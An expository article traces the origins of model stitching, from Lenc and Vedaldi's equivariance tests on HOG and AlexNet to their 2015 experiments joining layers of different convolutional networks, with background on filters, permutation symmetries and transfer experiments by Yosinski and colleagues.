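# The origins of model stitching as a test of equivalence between convolutional networks

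## Convolutional networks, their layers and the problem of comparing them

Model stitching compares two trained neural networks by joining the early layers of one to the late layers of the other with a small trained map, then measuring how well the combined network does its task. A good result is evidence that the early layers of the first network supply what the late layers of the second need. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced the method for networks that classify images, and two research groups took it up again in 2021.

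All of this early work concerns convolutional networks, and it makes little sense without some idea of what such a network computes.

### From pixels to class scores

A colour image is a grid of positions, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional network turns this grid into a second grid, the second into a third, and so on, until it produces a list of scores, one for each class of object. Each step is a layer, and a network's depth is its number of layers.

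Most layers use filters, which are small blocks of weights. A filter might be 11 positions wide, 11 high and 3 colours deep, for a total of 363 weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number underneath it and adds up the products. The sum is large when the patch resembles the pattern in the filter, such as an edge at a certain angle. The network repeats this across the image with the same weights, producing a grid of sums called a channel. A layer has dozens or hundreds of filters, so its output is a stack of channels that share the same grid of positions. The filters of the next layer span all the channels in this stack.

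After the sum comes a very simple nonlinear step, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write the filter and the ReLU together in one line:

$$f_{i,j,k} = \max(w_k^T x_{i,j},\ 0)$$

Here $x_{i,j}$ is the patch centred on position (i, j), $w_k$ holds the weights of filter k, and $f_{i,j,k}$ is the activation in channel k at that position. Usually each filter also has a bias, a constant that the network adds before the ReLU. Without the ReLU or another nonlinear function between them, the filter layers would be equivalent to one large weighted sum, so stacking them would gain nothing.

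Pooling layers shrink the grid. Max-pooling, the most common kind, keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. As the grid gets coarser, each remaining position depends on a larger region of the original image.

AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues built in 2012, is the network in most of the early stitching experiments. Lenc and Vedaldi (2018), in *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence*, the much longer journal version of the 2014 paper, give its dimensions for an input of 227×227 pixels:

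| Layer | Filter size | Positions | Channels | Positions after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 11×11 | 55×55 | 96 | 27×27 |
| C2 | 5×5 | 27×27 | 256 | 13×13 |
| C3 | 3×3 | 13×13 | 384 | no pooling |
| C4 | 3×3 | 13×13 | 384 | no pooling |
| C5 | 3×3 | 13×13 | 256 | 6×6 |
| F6 | whole grid | 1 | 4,096 | no pooling |
| F7 | whole grid | 1 | 4,096 | no pooling |
| F8 | whole grid | 1 | 1,000 | no pooling |

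The last three layers are fully connected. Each output has a separate weight for every input, and the outputs are no longer arranged in a grid of positions. F8 has 1,000 outputs because AlexNet sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ILSVRC12, the 2012 edition of a recognition contest based on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The usual measure of performance is the top-1 error, the share of test images whose highest-scoring class is wrong. Guessing uniformly at random would give an expected error of 99.9%.

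The 2018 experiments also used two later networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers in five blocks, all with 3×3 filters, followed by three fully connected layers as in AlexNet. ResNet-50 is deeper and ends with a single fully connected layer. It adds the input of each small group of layers to the output of that group, which makes such deep networks trainable. In the versions that Lenc and Vedaldi used, the top-1 error was 42.6% for AlexNet, 28.5% for VGG-16 and 24.6% for ResNet-50.

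### Cutting a network in two

A network is a chain of steps, so one can cut it after any of them. If φ is everything before the cut and ψ is everything after it, the whole network is ψ(φ(x)) for an image x. The function φ, called a representation, takes an image and returns the activations at the chosen layer as one long list of numbers. The function ψ takes that list and returns class scores.

The two parts are usually thought of as a feature extractor and a classifier. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes AlexNet and VGG as sharing one pattern, in which convolution and pooling extract features and fully connected layers process them. Lin and colleagues likewise describe the convolutional layers as feature extractors with a traditional classifier on top. This is a fair description of why people designed the networks this way, but it places the boundary only between the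 convolutional layers and the classifier. Under the definition of φ, a cut after C2 gives a representation just as a cut after C5 does, and the stitching experiments use this freedom to try one layer after another.

The definition also covers features that no network produced. Before 2012, computer vision researchers mostly designed φ by hand and trained only a classifier on top of it. Lenc and Vedaldi repeatedly use the example of HOG (histogram of oriented gradients). HOG divides the image into small blocks, usually of 8×8 pixels, and records a histogram of the directions in which brightness changes in each block. It then normalises these histograms over groups of neighbouring blocks, so that changes in lighting have little effect. HOG has no trained weights, but it still maps an image to a list of numbers, and Lenc and Vedaldi point out that a small convolutional network can compute it.

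### Linear maps and the 1×1 convolution

Comparing two representations, or feeding one into a network that expects the other, requires a map between them. The simplest useful kind is a linear map, y = Ax, in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. An affine map, y = Ax + b, also adds a constant to each output.

Even this simple kind of map can be very large for convolutional layers. AlexNet's C3 has 13×13 positions and 384 channels, or 64,896 numbers per image. A linear map between two such layers, with a separate weight for every pair of input and output, has 64,896 × 64,896 weights. That is about 4.2 billion, compared with about 60 million in all of AlexNet. At four bytes per weight, the map would take up about 17 gigabytes.

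The map needs far fewer weights if it uses the same ones at every position, as the filters themselves do. It multiplies the 384 numbers at each of the 169 positions by the same 384×384 matrix and writes the 384 results at the same position in the output. This is called a 1×1 convolution because its filters are one position wide and one position high. It needs 384 × 384 = 147,456 weights, plus 384 biases if the map is affine, for a total of 147,840 parameters. A map with separate weights for every pair of input and output positions would need 169² = 28,561 times as many weights.

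Lin and colleagues put 1×1 convolutions, each followed by a ReLU, inside the layers of a new network to make it more powerful. They described the operation as a weighted linear recombination of the channels, which also describes a 1×1 convolution used to map between networks. A 1×1 convolution can reorder, rescale, blend or drop channels, but it cannot move anything from one position to another. If one network stored the left half of the image where another stored the right half, a 1×1 convolution could not correct the mismatch.

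### The same function in a different order

Suppose a network has to say which half of a picture is brighter. It receives two numbers, the brightness of the left half, l, and of the right half, r. It has two hidden units:

- unit 1 computes max(l − r, 0)
- unit 2 computes max(r − l, 0)

The output of this network, network A, is unit 1 minus unit 2. A positive output means "left" and a negative output means "right". Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, and its output is unit 2 minus unit 1.

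The two networks give the same answer for every picture, but their hidden activations differ. For l = 5 and r = 2, those of A are (3, 0) and those of B are (0, 3). Whenever unit 1 of either network is active, unit 1 of the other is at zero, so a unit-by-unit comparison would show no similarity. Applying the late part of B to the hidden activations of A gives 0 − 3 = −3, which means "right". This combined network is wrong on every picture whose halves differ in brightness, though A and B are always correct. Adding a 2×2 matrix that swaps the two activations where the parts join makes the combined network correct on every picture.

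The same is true of larger networks. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the general argument for a network of the form W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and σ is a function such as ReLU that acts on each unit separately. If P is a permutation matrix, which only reorders the units, then replacing W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ leaves the network's function unchanged. This is because σ treats all units alike, so reordering before it has the same effect as reordering after it, and Pᵀ cancels P. The channels of a convolutional network can be reordered in the same way (*Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights*, 2025). With 384 channels there are more than 10⁸²⁷ possible orders, and training from a random start does not favor any of them. With ReLU, one can also multiply a unit's incoming weights by ten and divide its outgoing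 weights by ten without changing the function.

Differences in the order and scale of units are fairly harmless, since a single matrix undoes them. Other differences are harder to handle. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden ReLU units on XOR, where the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. They compared hidden layers using a table of inner products between the activations for each pair of inputs, which does not depend on the order of the units. They then added a unit with an outgoing weight of zero to one of the trained networks, duplicated that unit and rescaled the copies. These additions contribute nothing to the output, so it stayed the same for every possible input, but the table moved towards that of a trained network that solves XOR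 by a different function. Two networks with exactly the same function can therefore have nearly uncorrelated tables, so ignoring the order of the units is not enough to make a comparison safe. The researchers constructed these cases on purpose, in networks with one hidden layer, so the results show what can happen but not how often ordinary training produces it.

Any comparison of two networks therefore has to say which differences it ignores. Direct plugging ignores none, and it fails on networks A and B. A comparison that allows reordering ignores order only. One that allows a 1×1 convolution also ignores scale and any reversible mixing of channels, and it can discard superfluous units like those of Theiss and colleagues. (Similarity indices, single numbers computed from two sets of activations, involve the same kind of choice.)

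The map between two representations has to be simple for its existence to mean anything. Lenc and Vedaldi observe that if a representation is invertible, meaning that the image can be recovered from it, then a map from it to any other representation must exist, because one can recover the image and then compute the other representation. If any map were allowed, raw pixels would therefore match every trained network. Lenc and Vedaldi argue for linear maps because the next stage of processing, whether a linear classifier or another layer of filters, itself begins with a linear operation. This is a sensible reason, but it does not rule out other choices.

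### The question of 2014

Training begins from random weights and changes them little by little to reduce the error on the training images. This problem is not convex, meaning that its error surface is not shaped like a single bowl. In a convex problem, the starting point would hardly matter, and the point halfway between two best solutions would also be a best solution. Networks A and B are both perfect, but averaging their weights makes every weight zero, so the resulting network outputs zero for every picture. Because the problem is not convex, the same design trained twice from different random weights on the same data ends up with different weights, and hence with different activations at every layer.

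Lenc and Vedaldi asked whether such differences are "genuine or just apparent". When they connected the early layers of one trained network directly to the late layers of another, the top-1 error on ILSVRC12 was above 99%, close to blind guessing. This high error does not show whether the differences are genuine, because two networks that differ only in the order of their channels could fail just as badly as two networks with nothing in common. Telling these cases apart requires inserting a map between the two parts and measuring how much of the performance it restores.

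## The equivariance tests of 2015 and their 2018 extension

Before joining two networks, Lenc and Vedaldi worked out how to fit a map within a single network. They flipped, rotated or shrank the input image and looked for a map that predicts how the activations change. These tests fill most of the paper that they posted in 2014 and presented at a conference in 2015. They adapted the same method to build the stitching layer, and one test result, about which error to minimise when fitting the map, also applies to training that layer.

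### Why invariance is too blunt

Computer vision researchers had mostly wanted their representations to be invariant. A representation φ is invariant to a transformation g, such as a rotation by 10°, if φ(gx) = φ(x), where x is an image and gx is the transformed image. Tilting a photograph of a cat does not change its correct label, so a representation that does not change with the tilt makes classification easier.

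In the 2018 version, Lenc and Vedaldi give two reasons for not stopping at invariance. The first is that exact invariance accumulates over repeated transformations. If shrinking an image by 10% never changes the representation, then doing so fifty times does not change it either, even though an image 227 pixels wide would by then be about one pixel wide. The second is that what counts as a nuisance depends on the task. For example, a cat's position is essential for locating it, even though it is irrelevant for naming it.

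They therefore tested for a more general property. A representation is equivariant to g if there is a map M_g such that

$$\phi(gx) \approx M_g\,\phi(x) \quad \text{for every image } x$$

The map M_g computes the representation of the transformed image from the representation of the original alone. Invariance is the special case in which M_g is the identity.

Any invertible representation φ satisfies the definition as it stands, because M_g can be set to φ ∘ g ∘ φ⁻¹, which recovers the image, transforms it, and computes the representation again. Unrestricted maps between two networks are uninformative for the same reason. The problem arises in practice, because earlier work had shown that HOG is at least approximately invertible.

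Lenc and Vedaldi also require M_g to be simple, which in practice means affine, and to be the same for all images. Simplicity alone would not be enough, because for any single image some matrix will turn φ(x) into φ(gx), provided φ(x) is not all zeros. A matrix that does this for a thousand images it was not fitted to is much harder to find, and it has to reflect a regularity in how φ encodes geometry.

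### The mirror image of a histogram

HOG has such a map for left-right flips, and one can write it down without any data. In a toy version with two cells side by side, each cell holds three numbers for the strength of its left-leaning, upright and right-leaning edges. Mirroring the image swaps the two cells and, within each cell, swaps the left-leaning and right-leaning values. If the left cell holds (5, 1, 0) and the right cell (2, 0, 7), then after the flip the left cell holds (7, 0, 2) and the right cell (0, 1, 5). These are the same six numbers in a different order, and the reordering is the same for any image, so M_g is a permutation matrix.

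Real HOG works the same way with more numbers. *HOG features*, a tutorial for the open-source vision library VLFeat, describes a default version with 31 numbers per cell and a function that returns their permutation for a flip. A single line in the accompanying code, *vl demo hog*, reverses the columns of cells and reorders the numbers within each cell. The result is identical to the HOG of the flipped image, as long as the image contains a whole number of cells.

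Upside-down flips and rotations by 180° are also exact permutations. Rotations by 90° are only approximate permutations, because most implementations sort edge directions into 9 bins covering 180°. Each bin is 20° wide, so a 90° rotation shifts an edge's direction by four and a half bins.

Convolutional networks are equivariant to translation by design. They apply the same filters at every position, so shifting the image shifts the activations, apart from effects at the borders and from the coarseness of the grid. The design doesn't guarantee equivariance to flips or rotations, so for these the map from the original image's activations to the transformed image's has to be learned from data.

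### Estimating the map from images

Lenc and Vedaldi write M_g as a matrix A_g plus a constant vector b_g and choose both to minimise

$$E(A_g, b_g) = \lambda\,R(A_g) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(\phi(gx_i),\ A_g\phi(x_i) + b_g\big)$$

The sum runs over n training images. The loss ℓ measures how far the predicted representation is from the true one, R penalises unwanted kinds of matrices, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

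The penalty matters a great deal because the matrix A_g is so large. Without a penalty, the fit is ordinary least squares. Ridge regression, the standard remedy, penalises the sum of the squared entries, which makes all of them smaller but rarely makes any of them zero. This suits the problem poorly, because each row of A_g predicts one number in the new representation, and in a permutation matrix each row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

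Lenc and Vedaldi therefore set a hard limit of k non-zero entries per row. They fitted these sparse matrices by forward selection, which adds one useful input to a row at each step.

A further restriction comes from geometry. If the image rotates by 45°, each cell in the new representation can be traced back to the part of the original image that has landed there, and only the cells near that spot should help to predict it. Each row may therefore use only an m×m neighbourhood of cells around the traced-back position, a restriction Lenc and Vedaldi call structured sparsity. The neighbourhoods are fixed in advance, and the data determine how the cells within them are combined.

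### The test on HOG

For HOG, they fitted each map on 1,000 ImageNet contest images and tested it on 1,000 others. Each map predicted a 5×5 array of cells from a 9×9 array, which was larger so that rotated content would not fall off the edge. They measured the error with the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the entries and suits histograms better than Euclidean distance does.

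Lenc and Vedaldi estimated that the full matrix has about 1 million coefficients, though with 31 numbers per cell it would be nearer 2 million. Least squares overfitted badly because it had too few equations. Each row has 9 × 9 × 31 = 2,511 unknowns but only 1,000 equations, if each image supplies one example. Ridge regression did much better, and forward selection with k = 5 did better still, using 0.2% of the coefficients.

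Rotation by 180° is the most informative case because the correct map is known to be a permutation. Forward selection recovered it with zero error. Least squares and ridge regression did not, although both could represent it. A poor result from a fitted map can therefore mean that the fitting failed rather than that no good map exists. This caution applies to every experiment of this kind, including stitching.

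Restricting the neighbourhood removed most of the difficulty. In a test with a 45° rotation and neighbourhoods of up to 3×3 cells, the three methods performed almost equally well. This makes sense, as each row then has at most 279 possible inputs. The best setting was k = 5 with m = 3. The restriction also cut the fitting time for a 9×9 array from 281 seconds to 13.

Lenc and Vedaldi also tested the predicted features in a classifier, since a small reconstruction error does not guarantee that the features are useful. They trained a linear classifier to tell cat faces from dog faces, then rotated or rescaled the test images and used M_g to compensate. Performance stayed nearly identical to the original at every angle and scale, whereas without M_g the classifier failed quickly, especially under rotation.

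With a linear classifier, one can also apply the map in advance to the classifier's weights instead of to the image features. Lenc and Vedaldi used this to estimate the pose of cat faces. They computed the features once instead of once per candidate pose, which made the search up to about 22 times faster with HOG and 9 to 12 times faster with AlexNet features, usually with a small loss of accuracy.

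### The transformation layer

For convolutional networks, the geometry restricts the map even further. A flip, rotation or rescaling treats every part of the image in the same way, so the map should combine channels in the same way at every position. This leads to what Lenc and Vedaldi call a transformation layer, which has two steps:

$$M_g\,\phi(x) = F_g * \big(P_g\,\phi(x)\big) + b_g$$

P_g moves the activations to their new positions and leaves the channels unchanged. It has no learned parameters, since g determines it completely. F_g is a bank of m×m filters, and the asterisk stands for convolution. The filters mix the channels, and when m > 1 they can also combine activations from neighbouring positions.

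The two steps do the same job as the hand-designed HOG flip. Suppose one channel responds to edges that lean left and another to edges that lean right. After a mirror flip, P_g moves each response to the correct position but leaves it in the wrong channel, so F_g has to swap the two channels.

A rotated position usually falls between grid points. Lenc and Vedaldi rounded it to the nearest point in 2015, but in 2018 they spread the activation over the four nearest points. In his doctoral thesis, *Representation of spatial transformations in deep neural networks*, Lenc (2018) adds that the filters started as an identity matrix, so training began with only a change of position.

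At AlexNet's C3, a transformation layer with m = 3 has about 1.3 million weights, compared with 4.2 billion for an unrestricted matrix. The same gradient descent that trains the network can also train the transformation layer.

That opens up a second way to judge the map. The objective above asks M_g to reproduce activations. But the activations of a network are only an intermediate product, and it is not obvious that Euclidean distance between them measures anything of importance. So Lenc and Vedaldi let the rest of the network be the judge. If y_i is the correct label of image i and ψ is again the part of the network after the cut, the task loss is

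$$E(A_g, b_g) = \lambda\,R(A_g) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i,\ \psi(A_g\,\phi(g^{-1}x_i) + b_g)\big)$$

Here ℓ is the classification loss originally used to train the network. φ receives the image transformed by g⁻¹, and the map has to reverse the effect of that transformation on the activations before they reach ψ. Both φ and ψ stay frozen, so training changes only the map.

### AlexNet, layer by layer

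Lenc and Vedaldi placed the map after each convolutional layer of AlexNet in turn. They inserted it between the filters and the ReLU because it was harder to learn after the ReLU, where no activation can be negative. The top-1 errors below are for the ImageNet validation images. The unmodified network's error is 43% on ordinary images.

| Position of the map | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | Shrinking to 71% | Rotation by 90° |
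|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 44% | 75% | 61% | 75% |
| C1 | 43% | 43% | 45% | 44% |
| C2 | 45% | 46% | 48% | 46% |
| C3 | 45% | 46% | 49% | 47% |
| C4 | 44% | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| C5 | 44% | 51% | 50% | 53% |

Turning the images upside down raises the error from 43% to 75%. A map at C1 removes all of that increase, and a map at C5 removes three quarters of it. The pattern is the same for rotation by 90°, with slightly higher errors.

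The success at C1 is perhaps not very surprising, because the output of C1 before the ReLU is a linear function of the pixels. The map therefore only has to build each upside-down filter out of the 96 existing filters, and if these include edges at many angles, it has most of what it needs. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) reports something similar in much smaller networks. Its autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their own input, had some up-down equivariance even though they had not been trained for it.

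By C5 the activations have passed through several nonlinear steps, so success there is more informative than success at earlier layers. Lenc and Vedaldi attribute the rising error to specialisation. Deeper layers respond to more specific content, the network was not trained on upside-down photographs, and there may be no perfect way to convert features that its training did not require.

Lenc and Vedaldi write that for horizontal flips and rescaling, a learned map is no better than leaving the features unchanged, because the network is already invariant to both. The results for flips fit this explanation, but those for shrinking do not quite fit. When the image is shrunk, the error is 61% without a map and 45% to 50% with one, a clear improvement. The claim fits the results better if "unchanged" refers only to the channels, after P_g has moved the activations to their new positions.

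### Which channels are invariant

The transformation layer makes it possible to check this channel by channel. A channel is invariant if the map predicts it from itself alone, moving its activations to new positions without using other channels. In practice, no channel meets this definition exactly. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore scored each channel by how much of its row in the map lies on the diagonal. They replaced the best-scoring rows with a plain copy, allowing a change of scale, and counted how many they could replace before classification performance fell by more than 5% relative to the full map.

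| Layer | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | Shrinking to 71% | Rotation by 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 54.2% | 55.2% | 99.0% | 43.8% |
| C2 | 51.2% | 17.6% | 27.0% | 10.5% |
| C3 | 62.0% | 34.4% | 76.8% | 31.3% |
| C4 | 89.3% | 32.3% | 98.4% | 26.3% |
| C5 | 99.6% | 18.4% | 98.4% | 21.9% |

The exact percentages depend on the 5% tolerance, a fairly arbitrary choice, but the contrast between horizontal and vertical flips is far too large for that to matter. At C1, slightly more than half of the channels are invariant to each flip. At C5, 255 of the 256 channels are invariant to a horizontal flip and only 47 to a vertical one.

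Nothing in AlexNet's architecture distinguishes left-right from up-down, so the difference must come from the training images. Photographs look plausible when mirrored but rarely appear upside down, and researchers often add mirrored copies to the training set. Lenc and Vedaldi also concluded in 2018 that equivariance turns into invariance for transformations that occur in training, and more so in deeper layers. They examined only trained networks, whereas *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) plots each layer's learned equivariance after every epoch of training, in convolutional networks, vision transformers and other designs.

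The 2018 version adds a cruder test of invariance that drops F_g and applies only P_g. If moving the activations is enough to match the full map, the channels must already be invariant. For horizontal flips, the channels become steadily more invariant with depth. In the early layers, which Lenc and Vedaldi call "anti-invariant", moving the activations without mixing the channels does serious harm.

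AlexNet works well on a mirrored photograph because everything in it is mirrored consistently. Applying only the change of position, P_g, at C1 does harm because it restores the original layout but leaves every small edge leaning the wrong way, a combination not found in photographs. Lenc and Vedaldi also converted the activations back into pictures, and the full map gave better pictures than P_g alone.

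### VGG-16 and ResNet-50

In 2018 they repeated the layer-by-layer test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, training each map on five rounds of 200,000 images. They published the results as curves without a table of numbers, but the curves clearly show that the first few layers transform easily in all three networks. The fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 transform much less well, and ResNet-50 stays equivariant to a greater depth than either.

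Lenc and Vedaldi attribute this to spatial resolution. A layer with a fine grid records where things are, so a flip or a rotation has positions to rearrange. After the last pooling layer, AlexNet has a 6×6 grid and VGG-16 has a 7×7 grid, and the next layer in each reduces it to a single position. ResNet-50 keeps a 7×7 grid until the end of its last block.

At the fully connected layers, only one position is left, so P_g has nothing to move and F_g becomes an unrestricted matrix between 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. The map there is as general as a linear map can be. Its failure therefore means either that no linear map would do well or that the training did not find one, and the HOG experiment shows that the second is possible.

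Resolution cannot be the whole explanation, though. AlexNet's C3, C4 and C5 all have a 13×13 grid, yet between C3 and C5 the error rises from 46% to 51% for vertical flips and from 47% to 53% for rotation. The specialisation that Lenc and Vedaldi proposed in 2015 is a reasonable candidate for the additional cause. The comparison between networks doesn't isolate resolution either, because ResNet-50 differs from VGG-16 in many other ways.

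### Faithful copies that classify badly

The result most relevant to stitching came from a 2015 comparison of fitting methods. Lenc and Vedaldi fitted maps for the vertical flip at each layer of AlexNet, both by forward selection, which minimises the reconstruction error, and by training a transformation layer on the task loss. They then scored every map on both measures.

At C1 and C2, forward selection was the better choice because it needed fewer training images, reproduced the activations more closely and classified about as well as the map trained on the task loss. From C3 onwards, forward selection still reproduced the activations much more closely, but its classification error was much higher.

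Squared error gives every activation the same weight, whereas the rest of the network may be very sensitive to errors in some activations and unaffected by errors in others. Suppose a layer has two activations. One varies between −100 and 100 and has no effect on the later layers. The other is either −1 or 1 and determines the class. A map that gets the large activation wrong by 1 and always gives 0 for the small one has a squared error of 1 + 1 = 2, but its output gives the later layers no usable information about the class. A map that gets the large activation wrong by 10 and the small one exactly right has a squared error of 100, yet the later layers classify perfectly.

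The ReLU might be the cause, because a map fitted before it is trained to distinguish values such as −3 and −8, which the ReLU sets to zero before they reach the next layer. In 2018 Lenc and Vedaldi tested this with two copies of the frozen network. One copy received the original image, and the other received the flipped image and passed its activations through the map. They trained the map to reduce the distance between the two sets of activations, measured only after the ReLU.

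The new map gave slightly better classification than forward selection and slightly worse than the map trained on the task loss. Euclidean distance, whether measured before or after the ReLU, did not strongly predict classification error, and Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that it should serve only as a proxy.

Lenc suggests in his thesis that the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each channel varies and how the channels vary together, might show whether the channels' different statistics are the cause, but he did not try it. This distance would solve the problem in the example above, where the important activation is also the small one. It would not help if the later layers used only one of two activations that vary equally, because it depends only on the activations and not on how the network uses them.

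The 2018 check also qualifies the 2015 comparison, because some of the gap in classification error may have little to do with the choice of loss. Forward selection keeps only a few coefficients per row and solves for them offline, while task-loss training learns full filters by gradient descent on many more images. When a reconstruction loss was also trained by gradient descent on more data, it came close to the task loss. Lenc and Vedaldi say that the small advantage of this reconstruction loss over forward selection may come from the extra data.

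The reversal holds despite this objection. Regardless of how the two maps were obtained, the one that reproduced the activations better classified worse, so reconstruction error is not a reliable guide to task error. The evidence is narrow, though, because the comparison covers one transformation in one network.

The definition of equivariance requires M_g φ(x) to be close to φ(gx), but a map trained on the task loss only has to give ψ features that it classifies correctly. Those features might be quite unlike any activations that the network produces by itself. A low top-1 error therefore shows that an affine map can make the transformed features usable again, but not that the features satisfy the definition.

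To compare two networks, Lenc and Vedaldi joined φ from one to ψ from the other with a stitching layer. They trained this layer on the task loss, because reproducing activations closely does not guarantee good performance on the task. Csiszárik and colleagues returned to this difference in 2021, when they compared stitching layers fitted to match activations with layers trained on the task loss.

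## The first stitching experiment, on AlexNet in 2015

In November 2014, the same month Lenc and Vedaldi posted their paper, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues published *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, in which they copied the early layers of a trained network into a new one and trained everything above them from scratch. This is the closest earlier work to stitching, but it replaces the late layers, which stitching keeps unchanged.

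### Transplants with retrained late layers

Networks trained on photographs nearly always learn first-layer filters for edges at various angles and for blobs of colour. Yosinski and colleagues call such features general, because they appear whatever the task. The last layer has to be specific, since each output stands for one class of one dataset. The features must change from general to specific somewhere in between, and the group wanted to find out where.

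They split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two sets of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer AlexNet-style network on each set. For each n from 1 to 7, they then copied the first n layers of the network trained on A, froze them, added randomly initialised layers on top and trained the new layers on B. If the resulting network does as well as one trained on B from the start, the first n layers learned from A are general enough to work for B too.

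As a control, they also copied the first n layers of network B and retrained the rest of B. The retrained network should perform as well as the original, because the discarded layers already worked well with the copied features. It did when one or two layers were copied, but it performed worse with three to six, and the drop in performance was largest at four and five.

Yosinski and colleagues attribute this to "fragile co-adaptation". When all the layers train together, features on neighbouring layers come to depend on one another in complicated ways, and gradient descent on the late layers alone does not recover an equally good solution. The problem almost disappears near the output, since only one or two layers are left to relearn.

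The control made it possible to separate different kinds of loss in the transplants from A to B. Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly, layer 3 slightly worse, and layers 4 to 7 clearly worse. At layers 3 to 5, most of the loss was of the kind also seen in the control, and specificity dominated only at layers 6 and 7. In a further experiment, A held man-made objects and B natural ones, and accuracy dropped by 25% by the last transplanted layer, compared with 8% for the random split. Each result is based on few runs because training a single network took nine and a half days.

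When n = 3, the retrained layers hold more than 97% of the network's weights, so training has a lot of freedom to fit them to the frozen layers' output. A good result shows that the features of A are a good enough basis for classifying B. It doesn't show whether network B's original late layers could have used those features, because the transplant does not include those layers. Stitching freezes both halves to test this. Lenc and Vedaldi make the same distinction in 2018, when they write that they neither change existing representations nor train new features, and study only how the representations are related.

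### The definition and the stitching layer

Lenc and Vedaldi, who presented their paper at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition in June 2015, defined equivalence in much the same way as equivariance. Two representations φ and φ′ are equivalent if there is a map E such that

$$\phi'(x) \approx E\,\phi(x) \quad \text{for every image } x$$

This experiment changes only the network, whereas the equivariance tests changed only the image. E has to be simple for the same reason as before.

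"Equivalence" is slightly too strong a word for this formula, which only requires a map from φ to φ′. Suppose φ records shape and colour, and φ′ records only shape. A map from φ to φ′ exists, because it only has to drop the colour, but no map from φ′ to φ can recover it. In 2018 Lenc and Vedaldi renamed the one-way relation "covering" and kept "equivalence" for pairs that cover each other.

The test of the definition needs two trained networks. The sender network supplies its early layers φ and the receiver network supplies its late layers ψ′. Lenc and Vedaldi cut both networks, froze these two parts and put a new layer E between them, the stitching layer. The stitched network, which they called a "Franken-CNN", computes ψ′(E φ(x)). They trained E, and nothing else, to minimise

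$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i,\ \psi'(E\,\phi(x_i))\big)$$

where y_i is the correct ImageNet label of image i and ℓ is the classification loss. The labels belong to the receiver's task, so the sender need not have seen ImageNet at all.

Although the definition is stated in terms of activations, they trained E on the task loss, as they had trained the transformation layers. They did this to avoid having to choose a distance between activations.

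The stitching layer is simpler than the transformation layer of the equivariance tests, because no activations have to move. If the two grids differ in size, the layer also resamples the activations. According to Lenc's thesis, it shrinks a grid by taking the nearest neighbour and enlarges it by bilinear interpolation, which blends the four nearest values. The AlexNet experiment probably did not need resampling, because the 2018 version lists the same grid sizes for all the networks involved.

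The thesis also describes the training in more detail than the 2015 paper. For the 2018 experiments, E started from random values and trained at a constant learning rate for seven rounds of 200,000 images, or 1.4 million image presentations. Starting from the identity or a random permutation instead, or changing the amount of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), made little difference. Yosinski and colleagues trained each base network for 450,000 steps of 256 images, or about 115 million presentations, so fitting a stitching layer took a little over 1% as many.

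The width of the filters in E is less clear. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, credit Lenc and Vedaldi with the idea of using a 1×1 convolution as a stitching layer. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, use 1×1 convolutions in their own convolutional networks and describe the 2015 method as a version of stitching. But the 2015 paper and the thesis both call the layer only "a bank of linear filters". 1×1 is a natural reading, though the paper's equivariance tests also used wider neighbourhoods.

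At AlexNet's C3, E would have nine times as many weights with 3×3 filters as with 1×1 filters. As in the equivariance tests, the cut at a convolutional layer falls between the filters and the ReLU, so E directly follows another linear step and the two merge into one. With 1×1 filters in E, the merged filters at C3 are just mixtures of the sender's own 3×3 filters, and the stitched network is no deeper than AlexNet and has no larger filters. With 3×3 filters in E, the merged filters would be 5×5, larger than any AlexNet has at that layer. The effect on the error may well be small, but anyone who wants to reproduce the 2015 numbers has to guess the size of E's filters.

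### Three senders and one receiver

The receiver was always AlexNet, with a top-1 error of 43% on the ImageNet validation images. Lenc and Vedaldi stitched three other networks into it:

- a network of nearly the same design, also trained on ImageNet, which they called IMNET
- a network trained on MIT Places, a collection of photographs labelled by the kind of scene, such as a kitchen or a beach, instead of by object
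- a network trained on a mixture of Places and ImageNet

In 2018 a network called CNET replaces IMNET, but the description is otherwise so similar that the two are probably the same network. CNET differs from AlexNet mainly in the order of max-pooling and a normalisation step that rescales the activations.

Connecting the networks directly, without a trained map, gave an error above 99%. The table shows the error after training E, with the increase over AlexNet's error, in percentage points, in brackets. Bansal and colleagues later named this increase the stitching penalty.

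| Cut after | ImageNet sender | Places sender | Sender trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 43% (0) | 43% (0) | 43% (0) |
| C2 | 46% (3) | 47% (4) | 46% (3) |
| C3 | 46% (3) | 50% (7) | 47% (4) |
| C4 | 46% (3) | 54% (11) | 49% (6) |
| C5 | 50% (7) | 65% (22) | 52% (9) |

After C1, AlexNet's later layers work as well with the first layer of any of the three senders as with AlexNet's own. Because C1 is linear in the pixels, this means that AlexNet's 96 filters, or good enough substitutes, can be made by combining the 96 filters of a network trained to recognise scenes. This fits the description by Yosinski and colleagues of a general first layer that detects edges and colour blobs.

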